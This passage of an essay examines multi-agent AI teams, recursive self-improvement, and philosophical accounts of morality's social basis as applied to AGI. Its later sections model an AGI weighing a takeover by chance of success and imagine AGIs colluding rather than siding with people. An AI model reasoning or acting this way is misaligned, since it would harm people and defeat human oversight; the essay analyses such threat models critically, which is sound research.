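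| A hydrogeology problem | 49.1 | 76.5 | +22.1% |
| Classifying the nodes of a network | 52.1 | 79.0 | +17.0% |
| Exploiting a flaw in a web browser | 3.75 | 5.40 | +16.7% |
| Active learning | 0.451 | 0.530 | −1.6% |
| Speeding up part of a language model | 0.724 | 1.334 | −7.9% |

The average gain across all twelve tasks was 27%, but it would be about 12% without the proof task.

A team costs ten times as much as an agent, so the same budget buys fewer attempts. Wang and colleagues explain why teams can still win with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ independent attempts is on average

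$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where $a_N$ is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. Henrich's account of net-makers relies on the same fact, that the best of many attempts lies further above the average. On the network task, separate agents had a standard deviation of 11.8 and teams one of 8.5. The model therefore predicts about 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. Going from ten attempts to a hundred adds only about one standard deviation, whereas working together raised the average by more than two. One huge team is a single attempt, so $a_1 = 0$ and it gains nothing from luck. The model predicted correctly which side would win on nine of the twelve tasks, and it did badly where many attempts had failed outright or had reached a ceiling.

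Scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to copying. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team, but it can leave a hundred agents all refining the same idea. The human groups that made virtual artefacts in Derex and Boyd's experiment likewise did best when they were large but only partially connected. The evidence on large teams is limited, with between one and five runs for each size. In the two largest teams, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, so agents may have missed some useful ideas.

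When workers could share findings only through a manager agent, the teams did worse than separate agents on the three tasks for which Wang and colleagues report the comparison. A higher-level unit evidently has to work well before it helps, which fits the admission that these structures don't yet work in machines.

The closest test of whether a solitary agent stops improving used the network task. Lone agents averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12, so they had more or less stopped improving, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues would expect. Two agents working together for 6 hours used the same total agent time as one working for 12, and they raised the average by 5.4 points. But taking the better of two separate 6-hour attempts also beat one 12-hour attempt, so part of what the lone agent lacked was a fresh start, which doesn't require another agent.

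### When company makes things worse

All these tasks came with a scorer. Without one, a group has to settle on an answer itself, perhaps by voting. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models the choice between one well-resourced agent and many cheaper ones. It assumes that an agent's vote is better than chance by an amount that grows as a power $\beta$ of the computation the agent receives. Suppose $n$ agents share a budget $B$ equally, their votes are independent and each is only slightly better than chance. The reliability of the majority then depends on

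$$\sqrt{n}\left(\frac{B}{n}\right)^{\beta} = B^{\beta}\, n^{\frac{1}{2}-\beta}$$

This grows with $n$ only if $\beta$ is below one half. So if doubling an agent's computation improves its advantage over chance by more than about 41%, the whole budget should go to one agent.

Agents that talk to each other rarely vote independently. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In the earlier research that Wang and colleagues review, debate did not reliably beat simpler ways of prompting one model, and without a scorer, a plain majority vote beat more elaborate schemes. Agents also gave way more often to larger majorities, and teams settled on compromises that were worse than their best member's answer. An agent that changes a correct answer because three others disagree makes the group less reliable.

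Whether coordination helps also depends on how good the single agent is. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites a comparison of five ways of organising agents across 260 configurations, all with the same tools and computation. The benefit of coordination shrank as the single agent became stronger. Wang and colleagues similarly found that teams of a better model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, added little on tasks that were easy for it but a lot on those that were still hard. So a more capable AGI might not need other agents for the tasks they help with now, but might still benefit from them on harder problems.

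### Whether agents develop a culture

A team that disbands after 12 hours of work has no culture to pass on. A better place to look for one is Moltbook, a social network where millions of AI agents post, comment and vote without a common task. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) defines AI socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour that is caused by lasting interaction in an AI-only society and would not have happened anyway. It concludes that, despite this activity, Moltbook "does not yet exhibit robust socialization".

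This may be due as much to the agents as to their society. If an agent's parameters stay fixed, its neighbours can change it only through the text it keeps and rereads. If it keeps little, it remembers little of its earlier contact with them. Such a network also offers no clear reward for adopting a good habit.

Habits spread within Wang and colleagues' teams. On the hydrogeology task, once one agent announced an experiment before running it, 88% of its teammates started doing so too. This modest convention is sensible because it prevents two agents from doing the same work. The agents shared a goal and could see which of them was making progress. But the convention ended with the run, so no later team could improve on it.

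The NanoGPT speedrun is an example of people accumulating improvements. In this public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, contributors build on the current record. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements together made training 33 times faster, an average gain of a little over 4% each. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, had six models work on the speedrun independently, each with up to $10,000 of computing, and they made only small contributions. They started from the 78th record, after people had found the easy gains, so their results can't be fairly compared with the whole 33-fold improvement. The comparison would be fairer if agents could also build on each other's published improvements, as the human contributors did.

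### Chollet and Yudkowsky on self-improvement

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, replied to this idea in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most of what makes humans capable lies outside individual brains, in language, tools, books and institutions.
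2. No individual human has designed a mind greater than her own. Civilisation as a whole is what improves itself.
3. Civilisation improves itself gradually, because each advance meets a new bottleneck. Science, for example, needs ever more researchers to keep progress steady.
4. Therefore no single AI will improve itself explosively.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, answered in the same year. He argued that the brain must matter a great deal, because chimpanzees living among humans have access to human civilisation but gain very little from it. He also objected that the history of science shows only what happens when the researchers' brains stay the same, whereas a machine that improved itself would be changing the researcher.

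They are both partly right about the first premise. A human who grew up without any culture would not build a rocket either, so human ability seems to depend on brain and culture together, as the area of a field depends on its length and width. It makes little sense to ask which contributes more. But this gives Chollet's conclusion little support, because a better brain in the same civilisation could still achieve a lot more.

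Yudkowsky's other objection weakens the analogy with science, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would happen, because a self-improving machine's improvements could also get harder to find. He emphasised AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go in days without any society. This is a counterexample to the claim that one system can't outdo what a civilisation has accumulated. But Go is a game, so a program can compute who won, whereas a program that designs medicines has to wait to see whether they work in patients.

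Chollet and Yudkowsky both later changed their emphasis. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which treats intelligence as a property that an individual system has to some degree. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include being easy to copy among a machine's advantages over a brain, so their concern extends beyond one mind working alone.

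### How strong the feedback is

Economists have since restated the dispute as a question about quantities. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI would make AI research accelerate with no growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing. Three numbers matter in their basic model. Let $s$ be the percentage change in the pace of new algorithmic improvements when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI. Let $c$ be the percentage by which the same 1% raises the capability of AI systems, and $r$ the percentage by which 1% more capability speeds up the search for improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if

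$$s + rc > 1$$

With invented values of $s = 0.4$, $r = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the sum $s + rc$ is 0.8 and progress gradually stops accelerating. If AI becomes more useful in research and $r$ rises to 0.9, the sum is 1.12 and progress keeps accelerating.

The model allows for much of what Chollet had in mind. Research may run short of human judgement, data or computing for experiments, which would reduce $r$ or $c$. But in this model bottlenecks vary in severity and can ease, so they don't make an explosion impossible in principle. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar threshold, modelled on the number epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will grow, and notes that AI need not reach any particular level of capability to cross it.

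Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from existing data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and say it has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

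Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun publishing figures on how much of its research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic's index has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did 26% of the work at that level in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records and had Claude rate them, which is less reassuring than an independent rating would be.

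For a newer study of the pace of progress, METR worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 and saw unpublished results. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers cannot verify much of the analysis.

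The pace can double even when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, just as a workshop that buys a better lathe may double its output without getting the next lathe any sooner. Still, the result is evidence against Chollet's expectation that progress would stay gradual, at least over a year. It doesn't test his claim about a single AI, because Claude works in a company with thousands of other agents, human researchers and a large supply of computing power.

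Anthropic's agents currently depend on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* says that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part took. If writing code takes half of a project's time and a machine does it instantly, the project takes half as long, and writing code even better won't shorten it further.

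Some of this waiting is for approval, which a company could stop requiring, though that might be a mistake. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the part that is harder to replace is deciding which problems are worth working on. Junior employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced ones design their own approach to a goal, and the most senior choose the problems. Collins would expect a machine to need a community of experts to make that choice. The index can't confirm this, because people may keep the decision for themselves even if Claude could make it.

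### A million copies

A developer can run a million copies of one model, so an AGI could work with many copies of itself. How useful the copies would be to one another depends on how much they differ. Each copy chooses its words partly at random, so copies with identical parameters still try different things. On the network task, one agent scored 52.1 on average, and the best of ten scored 69.1.

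Each extra copy soon adds less, though. Across Wang and colleagues' tasks, 50 separate agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. Better models may also vary less between runs. GPT-5.6-sol scored high but produced similar results each time, so running it repeatedly gained little. If a model would almost never try the right approach, a million attempts may fail in much the same way as ten.

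When copies have to vote or average their estimates, shared errors matter even more. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, an average over $n$ copies is only as accurate as one over

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent judges, and with 0.01 about a hundred. A scorer makes this less of a problem, because one lucky copy is then enough.

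Human beings also share most of their brain design, and they differ partly because they have led different lives. Developers could give copies of an agent different work and let each keep what it learned, so that over time the copies would come to differ as twins do. Without such differences, the copies would be poor critics of one another, because an argument that misled one would probably mislead the rest. They could still divide up a job efficiently, but they would miss much of the benefit that people get from having to answer to others.

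Researchers could test whether variety among agents leads to improvements that more experience alone does not. They could start two populations from the same model and give them the same total amount of work and computing. In one population, each copy would specialise and keep its own memories. In the other, all copies would share everything they learned. If the specialists were still finding improvements after the others had stopped, that would be good evidence that an artificial agent benefits from working with agents that have different knowledge.

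## Whether ethics presupposes social arrangements

People answer to one another for what they do as well as for what they say, and many philosophers think there would be no morality if they didn't. This claim could mean four different things. Suppose Anna has borrowed her neighbour's ladder and promised to return it by Sunday.

The content claim is that society supplies what morality requires. Without customs of owning, lending and promising, Anna would have no borrowed ladder to return. The capacity claim is that people become able to make moral judgements only through society. Anna understands what she owes because her parents once made her return a toy. The motive claim is that people do what is right because they live with others, as when Anna returns the ladder to stay on good terms with the neighbours. Anna ought to return it even if she is about to move abroad and doesn't care what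 anyone thinks. The authority claim is that this requirement binds her only because of her place among other people.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. The Nicaraguan homesigners couldn't count exactly because nobody had taught them, but the number of sheep in the story was still ten. Similarly, children might learn right and wrong only from other people, but cruelty would still be wrong whatever those people taught. Harry Collins's view that language models have no moral compass because they had no family is about the capacity for moral judgment, so it could be true even if none of morality's authority comes from society.

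### Hume's convention

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that justice depends on society for its content, motive and authority, but that some of morality does not. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he observes that nobody can take away another person's peace of mind, and that an attacker who injures someone's body gains no use of it. But a thief can carry off possessions and enjoy them, and there are never enough to satisfy everybody. Generosity doesn't solve the problem, because people are generous mainly to family and friends, and a devoted father may steal for his children.

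Hume thinks people solve the problem of insecure possessions with a convention. Each leaves the others' possessions alone on condition that they do the same. They needn't promise anything, just as two men can row a boat together without exchanging promises. Hume thinks property exists only once people have such a convention, so nobody can explain the rules of justice as protecting what people already owned. He calls the rules artificial but not arbitrary, since people facing this problem will always need something like them.

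Hume grants that a single just act can do harm, as when an honest man returns a fortune to a miser. But he argues that everyone gains from the system of justice as a whole, which works only if people follow general rules. In his account, people first adopt these rules out of self-interest, then come to approve of justice because they sympathise with those whom injustice hurts.

Hume (1751), in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, tests the theory by changing the circumstances. If nature provided everything in abundance, or if people cared about strangers as much as themselves, rules of property would be pointless. They would be just as pointless in extreme want. Hume then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak that they can't resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. He concludes that we should treat them gently, out of humanity, but that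 we would owe them no justice and they would have no rights. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Rules of justice bind people only where following the rules is useful to their society.
2. A society requires some degree of equality among its members.
3. The weak creatures are so unequal to us that they are not members of our society.
4. Therefore rules of justice do not bind us in our dealings with them.

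A rule against taking the creatures' food would be extremely useful to them, but Hume doesn't count their benefit because they don't belong to the society. They are outside it only because they are weak. *Hume on Resentment* points out that they can obey, give up possessions and resent their inferior position. So they could follow rules of justice and lack only the power to insist on them.

Hume says that humans are in this position towards animals. He adds that Europeans, because of their superiority over the American Indians, were tempted to imagine themselves in it too, and gave up all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He evidently disapproves, but on his theory their mistake about justice was to overestimate how unequal the two sides were. That hardly seems to be the main thing wrong with what they did.

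### Agreements between equals

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls adopted Hume's conditions and called them the circumstances of justice. These hold when many people share a territory, their powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, goods are moderately scarce, and people have different aims but can gain by cooperating. Rawls then asked which principles of justice people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or position.

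These two parts of the theory are in tension. The veil keeps the strong from using their strength to get better terms. If strength is irrelevant to what counts as fair, it is hard to see why it should affect whom we owe fairness. The British philosopher Brian Barry thought Rawls had combined two incompatible ideas, justice as a bargain that benefits everyone and justice as impartiality. A friendlier reading is that the circumstances of justice explain when people need rules, not who is entitled to protection under them. On that reading, Rawls accepts much of the content claim without basing the authority of justice on bargaining power.

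David Gauthier kept the bargain. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that purely self-interested people would have reason to accept moral constraints and to keep to them. His explanation is that people can partly see what sort of person they are dealing with. Suppose working alone pays 1, working with a partner pays 4, and cheating a trusting partner pays 6. If partners spot a cheat with probability $d$ and refuse to work with him, he gets on average

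$$1 \cdot d + 6(1-d) = 6 - 5d$$

This is less than 4 if $d$ is above 40%. If people recognise an honest partner, being honest is then to a person's advantage, even when a particular chance to cheat looks tempting.

Gauthier thus derives the content, motive and authority of morality from mutual advantage, and he accepted that such a morality excludes animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities. Many readers would take that as a reason to reject the theory. The argument about cheats also assumes that a cheat needs partners, since a bad reputation would not harm someone who did better alone.

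### Demands and practices

P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that holding people responsible consists in having what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and guilt. These attitudes express a demand for a reasonable degree of good will. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives me reason to resent him. People can also take an "objective" attitude, as a doctor may towards a delirious patient, and think about how to manage or treat someone rather than whether to blame him. Strawson thought that the practice of holding people responsible, as a whole, needs no justification from outside.

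Hume asked whether the weak creatures in his example could make us feel the effects of their resentment. For Strawson, resentment matters because it expresses a demand, and a demand can be reasonable even if the person making it cannot enforce it.

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall argues that moral obligations consist of demands that members of the moral community have the authority to make of one another and of themselves. If you are standing on my foot, you have a reason to move because pain is bad, and any bystander has the same reason to pull you off. But I can also demand that you move, and then you have another reason, which comes from my authority to make demands of you. For Darwall, the moral community includes everyone capable of making and answering such demands, whether or not they live together, so moral obligation doesn't require an actual society with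 courts and customs.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) is more about content and capacity. He imagines teaching chess to a clever child by giving her sweets for playing and more if she wins. As long as she plays only for the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. Once she cares about the skill and imagination that chess calls for, cheating defeats only herself. MacIntyre uses "practice" to mean a cooperative activity, such as chess, that has its own standards and rewards. He argues that people need honesty, justice and courage to take part in practices, and that they learn these virtues by taking part.

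MacIntyre's account plausibly describes how a person comes to care about more than winning. But a gang of forgers may also have high standards and be honest with one another. MacIntyre allowed that some practices may be evil, and judged practices by their place in a whole life and a moral tradition. A tradition can be cruel too, though, so his account explains how people learn morality better than it explains why morality binds them.

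### Sixty societies

If morality consists of ways to cooperate, societies everywhere should approve of similar things. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested this prediction. Its theory, morality as cooperation, identifies seven kinds of behaviour that help people benefit from situations in which everyone can gain. For example, people can avoid a fight over something by respecting whoever already has it or by deferring to a stronger rival.

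The researchers searched an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality. Two of them coded every paragraph for whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person who didn't know the hypothesis then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant, and the three resolved their disagreements by discussion. Of the 962 resulting judgements, 961 were that the behaviour was morally good.

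| Behaviour | Favourable paragraphs | Societies with at least one, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 54 |
| Helping relatives | 214 | 47 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 17 | 9 |

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who according to one report admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid. But according to seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

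The study counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made favourable judgements easy to find. Even so, the average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven values. Curry and colleagues reply that societies with more written about them tended to show more of the values, so much of the missing evidence may be due to incomplete reports. Anthropologists would also probably have mentioned a people who condemned helping relatives. The study is therefore good evidence that societies rarely condemn these behaviours, and weaker evidence that all societies approve of all seven. *About the Lab*, a page from an Oxford research group, lists a 2024 follow-up by Alfano, Cheong and Curry, who used software to search reports on 256 societies and again found most of the values in most societies.

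The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment printed with the 2019 study, objected that people also moralise things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of corpses. He also asked why people regard cooperation as a duty, rather than liking it as they like ice cream. Dogs cooperate too, presumably without any idea of duty. So the need to cooperate can't fully explain morality.

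More importantly for AGI, the results show little about what people think they owe to outsiders. Under the coding instructions, going to war for one's group counted as helping it, and respecting property meant not stealing "from your group at least". Fairness may not help outsiders either. Curry and colleagues mention that one way to settle a dispute is to divide the goods in proportion to bargaining power, which gives equal shares only to parties with equal power.

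*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) takes almost the opposite view of the content of morality, arguing that human morality is so plural and so dependent on context and history that the idea of a universally moral AI is ill-defined. This is partly compatible with the view of Curry and colleagues, who had the impression that societies rank the seven values differently, some putting family before group and others the reverse. Without a shared ranking, an AI system that relied on the shared values would have no answer whenever two of them conflicted. But people's disagreement about the ranking doesn't show that no ranking is better than another.

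### Who counts

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, two philosophers of technology, hold a relational view of moral status. They argue that it comes from how people live with a being and what it comes to mean to them, so a robot might acquire moral status. The usual method is to find out whether a being is conscious or can suffer and then decide how to treat it. They object that nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, and that people don't proceed this way. A family that has named a lamb and fed it from a bottle will refuse to eat it, without having learned anything new about the minds of sheep.

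This explains quite well how people come to care. It is weaker as an account of what they owe, because a lamb nobody has named can suffer just as much as a named one. It would also make a friendless person's status less secure than a popular person's. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another being can make a claim on us before we know what kind of being it is. But if the claim comes before any knowledge or friendship, it doesn't depend on how people live together, and the view is less social than it first appeared.

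### Morality without a society

Immanuel Kant thought that morality binds any rational being. In one of his examples, a man considers borrowing money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. Kant asks whether everyone could act on this policy. If they did, nobody would believe these promises and the policy would fail. The test involves other people only in imagination, so it doesn't matter whether a society enforces honesty. Promising is a social practice, so Kant can accept part of the content claim while rejecting the authority claim.

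Kant sharply separated duty from usefulness. He said that if the people of an island agreed to break up their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in prison. Few people would now agree with him about the execution, but it could hardly benefit a society that was about to end.

Utilitarians base morality on benefit, but they count the benefit to every being that has interests. Jeremy Bentham argued that an animal's moral standing depends on whether it can suffer, not on whether it can reason or talk. For a utilitarian, Hume's weak creatures have the same claim to consideration as anyone else whose suffering is as bad. On this view, social arrangements are tools, and people should change them if something else would produce more happiness.

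Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. They point out that a person who condemned slavery in a society that approved of it wasn't mistaken. A defender of the authority claim might answer that the critic was appealing to the society's other values, such as its religious ones. That may often be historically accurate, but it implies that a society whose values were all consistently cruel would be making no mistake. Realists, for their part, have trouble explaining how people discover moral truths. They also have trouble explaining why a being that knew those truths should care about them, so even if realism is right about authority, it doesn't supply a motive.

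### Animals, descendants and castaways

People who think ethics depends on society and people who reject that view give different answers about beings who can't take part in a bargain. Some of the answers below are inferred from the theory, not stated by its author.

| Account | Animals | Future people | A person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume on justice | No justice, but gentle treatment | Probably the same, since they can't make us feel their resentment | Has no use for justice |
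| Rawls | Outside the theory, though cruelty is wrong | Justice applies, because the choosers don't know their generation | Has nobody to share with fairly |
| Gauthier | Outside morality | Inside only because generations overlap | No moral constraints |
| Darwall | Can't make demands, but people can on their behalf | The same until they are born | Can hold himself to account |
| Morality as cooperation | Matter if people gain by protecting them | The same | Has nobody to cooperate with |
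| Relational view | Depends on how people live with them | Depends on how people think of them | Can have a relationship with what is around him |
| Kant | Cruelty is wrong because it hardens people towards one another | The same duties as to anyone | Has duties to himself |
| Utilitarianism | Their suffering counts directly | Their suffering counts directly | Should avoid causing suffering |

Alexander Selkirk, the sailor who spent four years alone on an island, tamed cats there. If he had tortured one for amusement, he would surely have done something wrong, and it would have been just as wrong if no ship had ever come for him. Gauthier's theory can't explain this. Kant's explanation isn't much better, because a man who will never see anyone again can't be dangerous to other people, however callous he becomes. The obvious explanation is the utilitarian one, that the cat suffers. Hume could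 agree that such cruelty is a vice, because he thought the virtue of humanity, unlike justice, doesn't depend on convention.

The distinction between mine and yours didn't apply while Selkirk was alone on the island. If he took a turnip from one side rather than the other, it's hard to see whose rights he could have infringed. The content claim is therefore convincing for property and for promises to other people, but not for cruelty.

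Mutual advantage and impartiality have different implications for future people. If a company buries poisonous waste in drums that will last 300 years, the people whom it eventually poisons can offer nothing in return for safer drums. Gauthier replied that each generation overlaps with the next, so cooperation continues in an unbroken chain. This reply works for arrangements such as a pension scheme, which every generation pays into and draws from, but much less well for a harm that skips the generations in between, all of whom benefit from the cheaper drums. Rawls's choosers would want safer drums because they might be among the people poisoned.

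These cases count against the authority claim, because some moral requirements bind a person whether or not anyone is in a position to demand anything in return. They don't count much against the motive claim, since an act can be wrong even if the person who commits it has no wish to avoid it. None of them tests the capacity claim. Selkirk had grown up with other people, and a person who hadn't might not be able to think of cruelty as wrong at all.

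### A being that does not need us

In Hume's example, human beings are the strong party. An AGI might one day be strong enough to put humans in the place of the weak creatures. Hume's *Enquiry* also describes a being that needs nothing outside itself to survive and reproduce. He thought such a being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, and would prefer itself to every other being whenever it could.

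The motive can be worked out with some invented numbers. Suppose an AGI gets 3 from cooperating with people. If it tries to take over, it gets 5 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With a probability $p$ of success, an attempt is worth $5p$ on average, so restraint pays only while

$$5p < 3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < 60\%$$

An AGI that cared only about its own payoff would therefore behave well at 59% and attack at 61%, even though its values had not changed. An observer who had seen only the good behaviour would have no warning of the attack. Changing one number at a time moves the threshold.

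| Situation | Cooperation | Successful takeover | Failed takeover | Restraint pays while the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3 | 5 | 0 | 60% |
| People have less to offer | 1 | 5 | 0 | 20% |
| Failure is costly | 3 | 5 | −5 | 80% |
| The AGI minds harming people | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |

Penalties help only against an AGI that might fail. If the chance of success is 80%, an attempt under the original numbers is worth 4, so people would have to offer the AGI more than that to keep it cooperating. If goods should be divided by bargaining power, this arrangement is fair, although most people would call it extortion. In the last row, concern for people lowers the value of success by 2, so a takeover is never worth more than cooperating. Hume thought the weak would have to rely on the humanity of the strong. In this example, that humanity is much more dependable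 than the bargain, as long as the AGI has it.

*Morality as Cooperation Part III* is the last in a series of essays on the forum LessWrong. The series proposes that people and AGIs could come to share a moral code because both would gain from cooperating, and the last part lists ways this could fail. Among humans, a few weaker people together can bring down the strongest, and nobody can use another person's abilities without persuading, employing or frightening them. But an AGI might take over computers much as a nation can conquer another and take its factories. An AGI might also become self-sufficient. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns was poorer for its isolation but survived, so it had no pressing need to cooperate. Similarly, an AGI might no longer need people if their share of the economy became small enough.

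One critic in the discussion around these essays argues that cooperation offers little to a being that can improve and copy itself. This is plausible for labour, since a copy can do the work a human partner would have done. It is less clearly true of knowledge, because copies make the same mistakes. But an AGI that wanted different knowledge could perhaps get it from other AGIs rather than from people.

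*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful. It responds to Nick Bostrom's fable about sparrows who plan to bring home an owl chick to help them before they have worked out how to tame an owl. The essay grants that the comparison may be right, but notes that many other relationships between species benefit both, and that these could also be models for AGI and humans. But mutual benefit can prevent conflict only while people provide something worth having. It would be a mistake to rely on this lasting, since AGI is being built largely to do the work that people now provide.

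Some participants would rather give an AGI a general friendliness towards any being with desires. But people might not like the results, because a perfectly impartial AGI that could create beings with more or stronger desires than ours might use our resources for them. A utilitarian who accepts impartiality towards animals has to explain why it would be wrong in this case.

Good will may also fail because the stronger party doesn't know what the weaker one needs. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* asks what a superintelligent AI would achieve by following instructions, leaving aside whether it would want to follow them. He imagines people who serve ants. One group spears anteaters and builds bridges, as ants might wish, but knows nothing about disease and watches the colonies die of a fungus. Another group enjoys killing anteaters, so it breeds them on farms.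 A later group sets up a council to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, but its members can't agree because nobody can ask the ants.

Unlike ants, people can discuss what they want in some detail, so the comparison may be too pessimistic. But it shows that the gentle treatment Hume called for has a weakness he didn't mention. A being that depends on kindness has to hope that a well-meaning master guesses right, because it lacks the standing to object when the master is wrong.

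### Whether restraint could survive the inequality

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on how heavy a burden the principle would place on a person compared with the burdens that other principles would place on others. This kind of agreement doesn't depend on bargaining power or on who could win a fight. People could reasonably reject a principle that let an AGI seize control, whether its chance of success was 61% or 100%, because they would lose everything so that it could gain 2.

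If Scanlon is right, an AGI's power alone would not free it from obligations to people. His theory bases morality on our relations with others, but doesn't treat it as a contract between equals. The theory doesn't imply that an AGI would care about its obligations, however. Scanlon thought that people are moved by a wish to be able to justify their actions to one another. An AGI without that wish could still take over, even if it understood the argument and agreed that people had good reason to object.

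Hume suggested that a lasting motive for keeping society's rules might come from upbringing. He noticed that people in a large society often lose sight of their interest in keeping the rules, but most keep them anyway. Parents teach children from infancy to think of honesty as honourable and theft as base, until the feeling is nearly as firm as their instincts. Someone brought up like this returns a lost wallet without checking whether honesty still benefits them. An AGI trained on human norms might similarly go on respecting people after it had stopped needing them.

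The comparison is encouraging but not exact. Hume says that concern for reputation helps strengthen the habit, and an AGI that needed nobody's good opinion would lack that support. An AGI might also be able to retrain itself, whereas people can't easily rewrite their own upbringing. But it would need a reason to do so, and an AGI that sincerely valued honesty would see the loss of that value as a reason not to. So the habit might last if the AGI had come to care about it, but probably not if it had only ever been a rule for getting along with stronger parties.

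Other AGIs could also restore something like the rough equality in Rawls's circumstances of justice. Suppose an AGI has an 80% chance of overpowering people, but would also have to defeat two rival AGIs, with an 80% chance against each. If the three outcomes are independent, its chance of winning all three contests is

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

At about 51%, restraint is again the better choice. *Morality as Cooperation Part III* gives several reasons to expect more than one AGI. Competing laboratories have similar abilities, developers make different versions of each model, and even the many copies of one model would have to coordinate to act together. Robots also lag behind other AI, so many systems will probably be in use before any could run the physical world without people.

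But the calculation assumes that the rivals would resist. They might join in if each one's share of the gains were worth more than 3, and AGIs that communicated faster with one another than with people might find that arrangement convenient. The European powers that met in Berlin in 1884 to agree on rules for claiming African territory were roughly equal, and they invited no Africans. A balance of power among AGIs would protect people only if some of the AGIs had a reason to side with people, perhaps because they had contracts with them or had learned norms that covered them too.

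## Whether an AGI could be governed by a society's norms

Whether learned norms would protect people from an AGI depends on how it could learn them and whether it would keep them. Developers use ratings to train language models on what people prefer. Gillian Hadfield, an economist who has taught law for decades, thinks that aligning models with such preferences reflects a misunderstanding of how people come to behave well. A new employee finds out what her colleagues accept and what they complain about, and mostly goes along with it, without anyone measuring and adjusting her preferences before her first day.

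Hadfield (2025) argues in *Alignment is social* that human groups work because their members share a view of which conduct is acceptable and enforce it on one another, even when an offence did them no personal harm. For example, someone who eats at the camp but never helps to find food may face criticism or expulsion. Because people disagree about new cases, groups also have institutions that settle what is acceptable, which for Hadfield include a supreme court, a council of elders and a regular discussion around the fire. The elders have authority because everyone knows that everyone else will look to them before deciding whom to punish.

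If this is right, a developer can't simply copy a society's norms into a model, because the norms keep changing. Hadfield gives the example of mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic.

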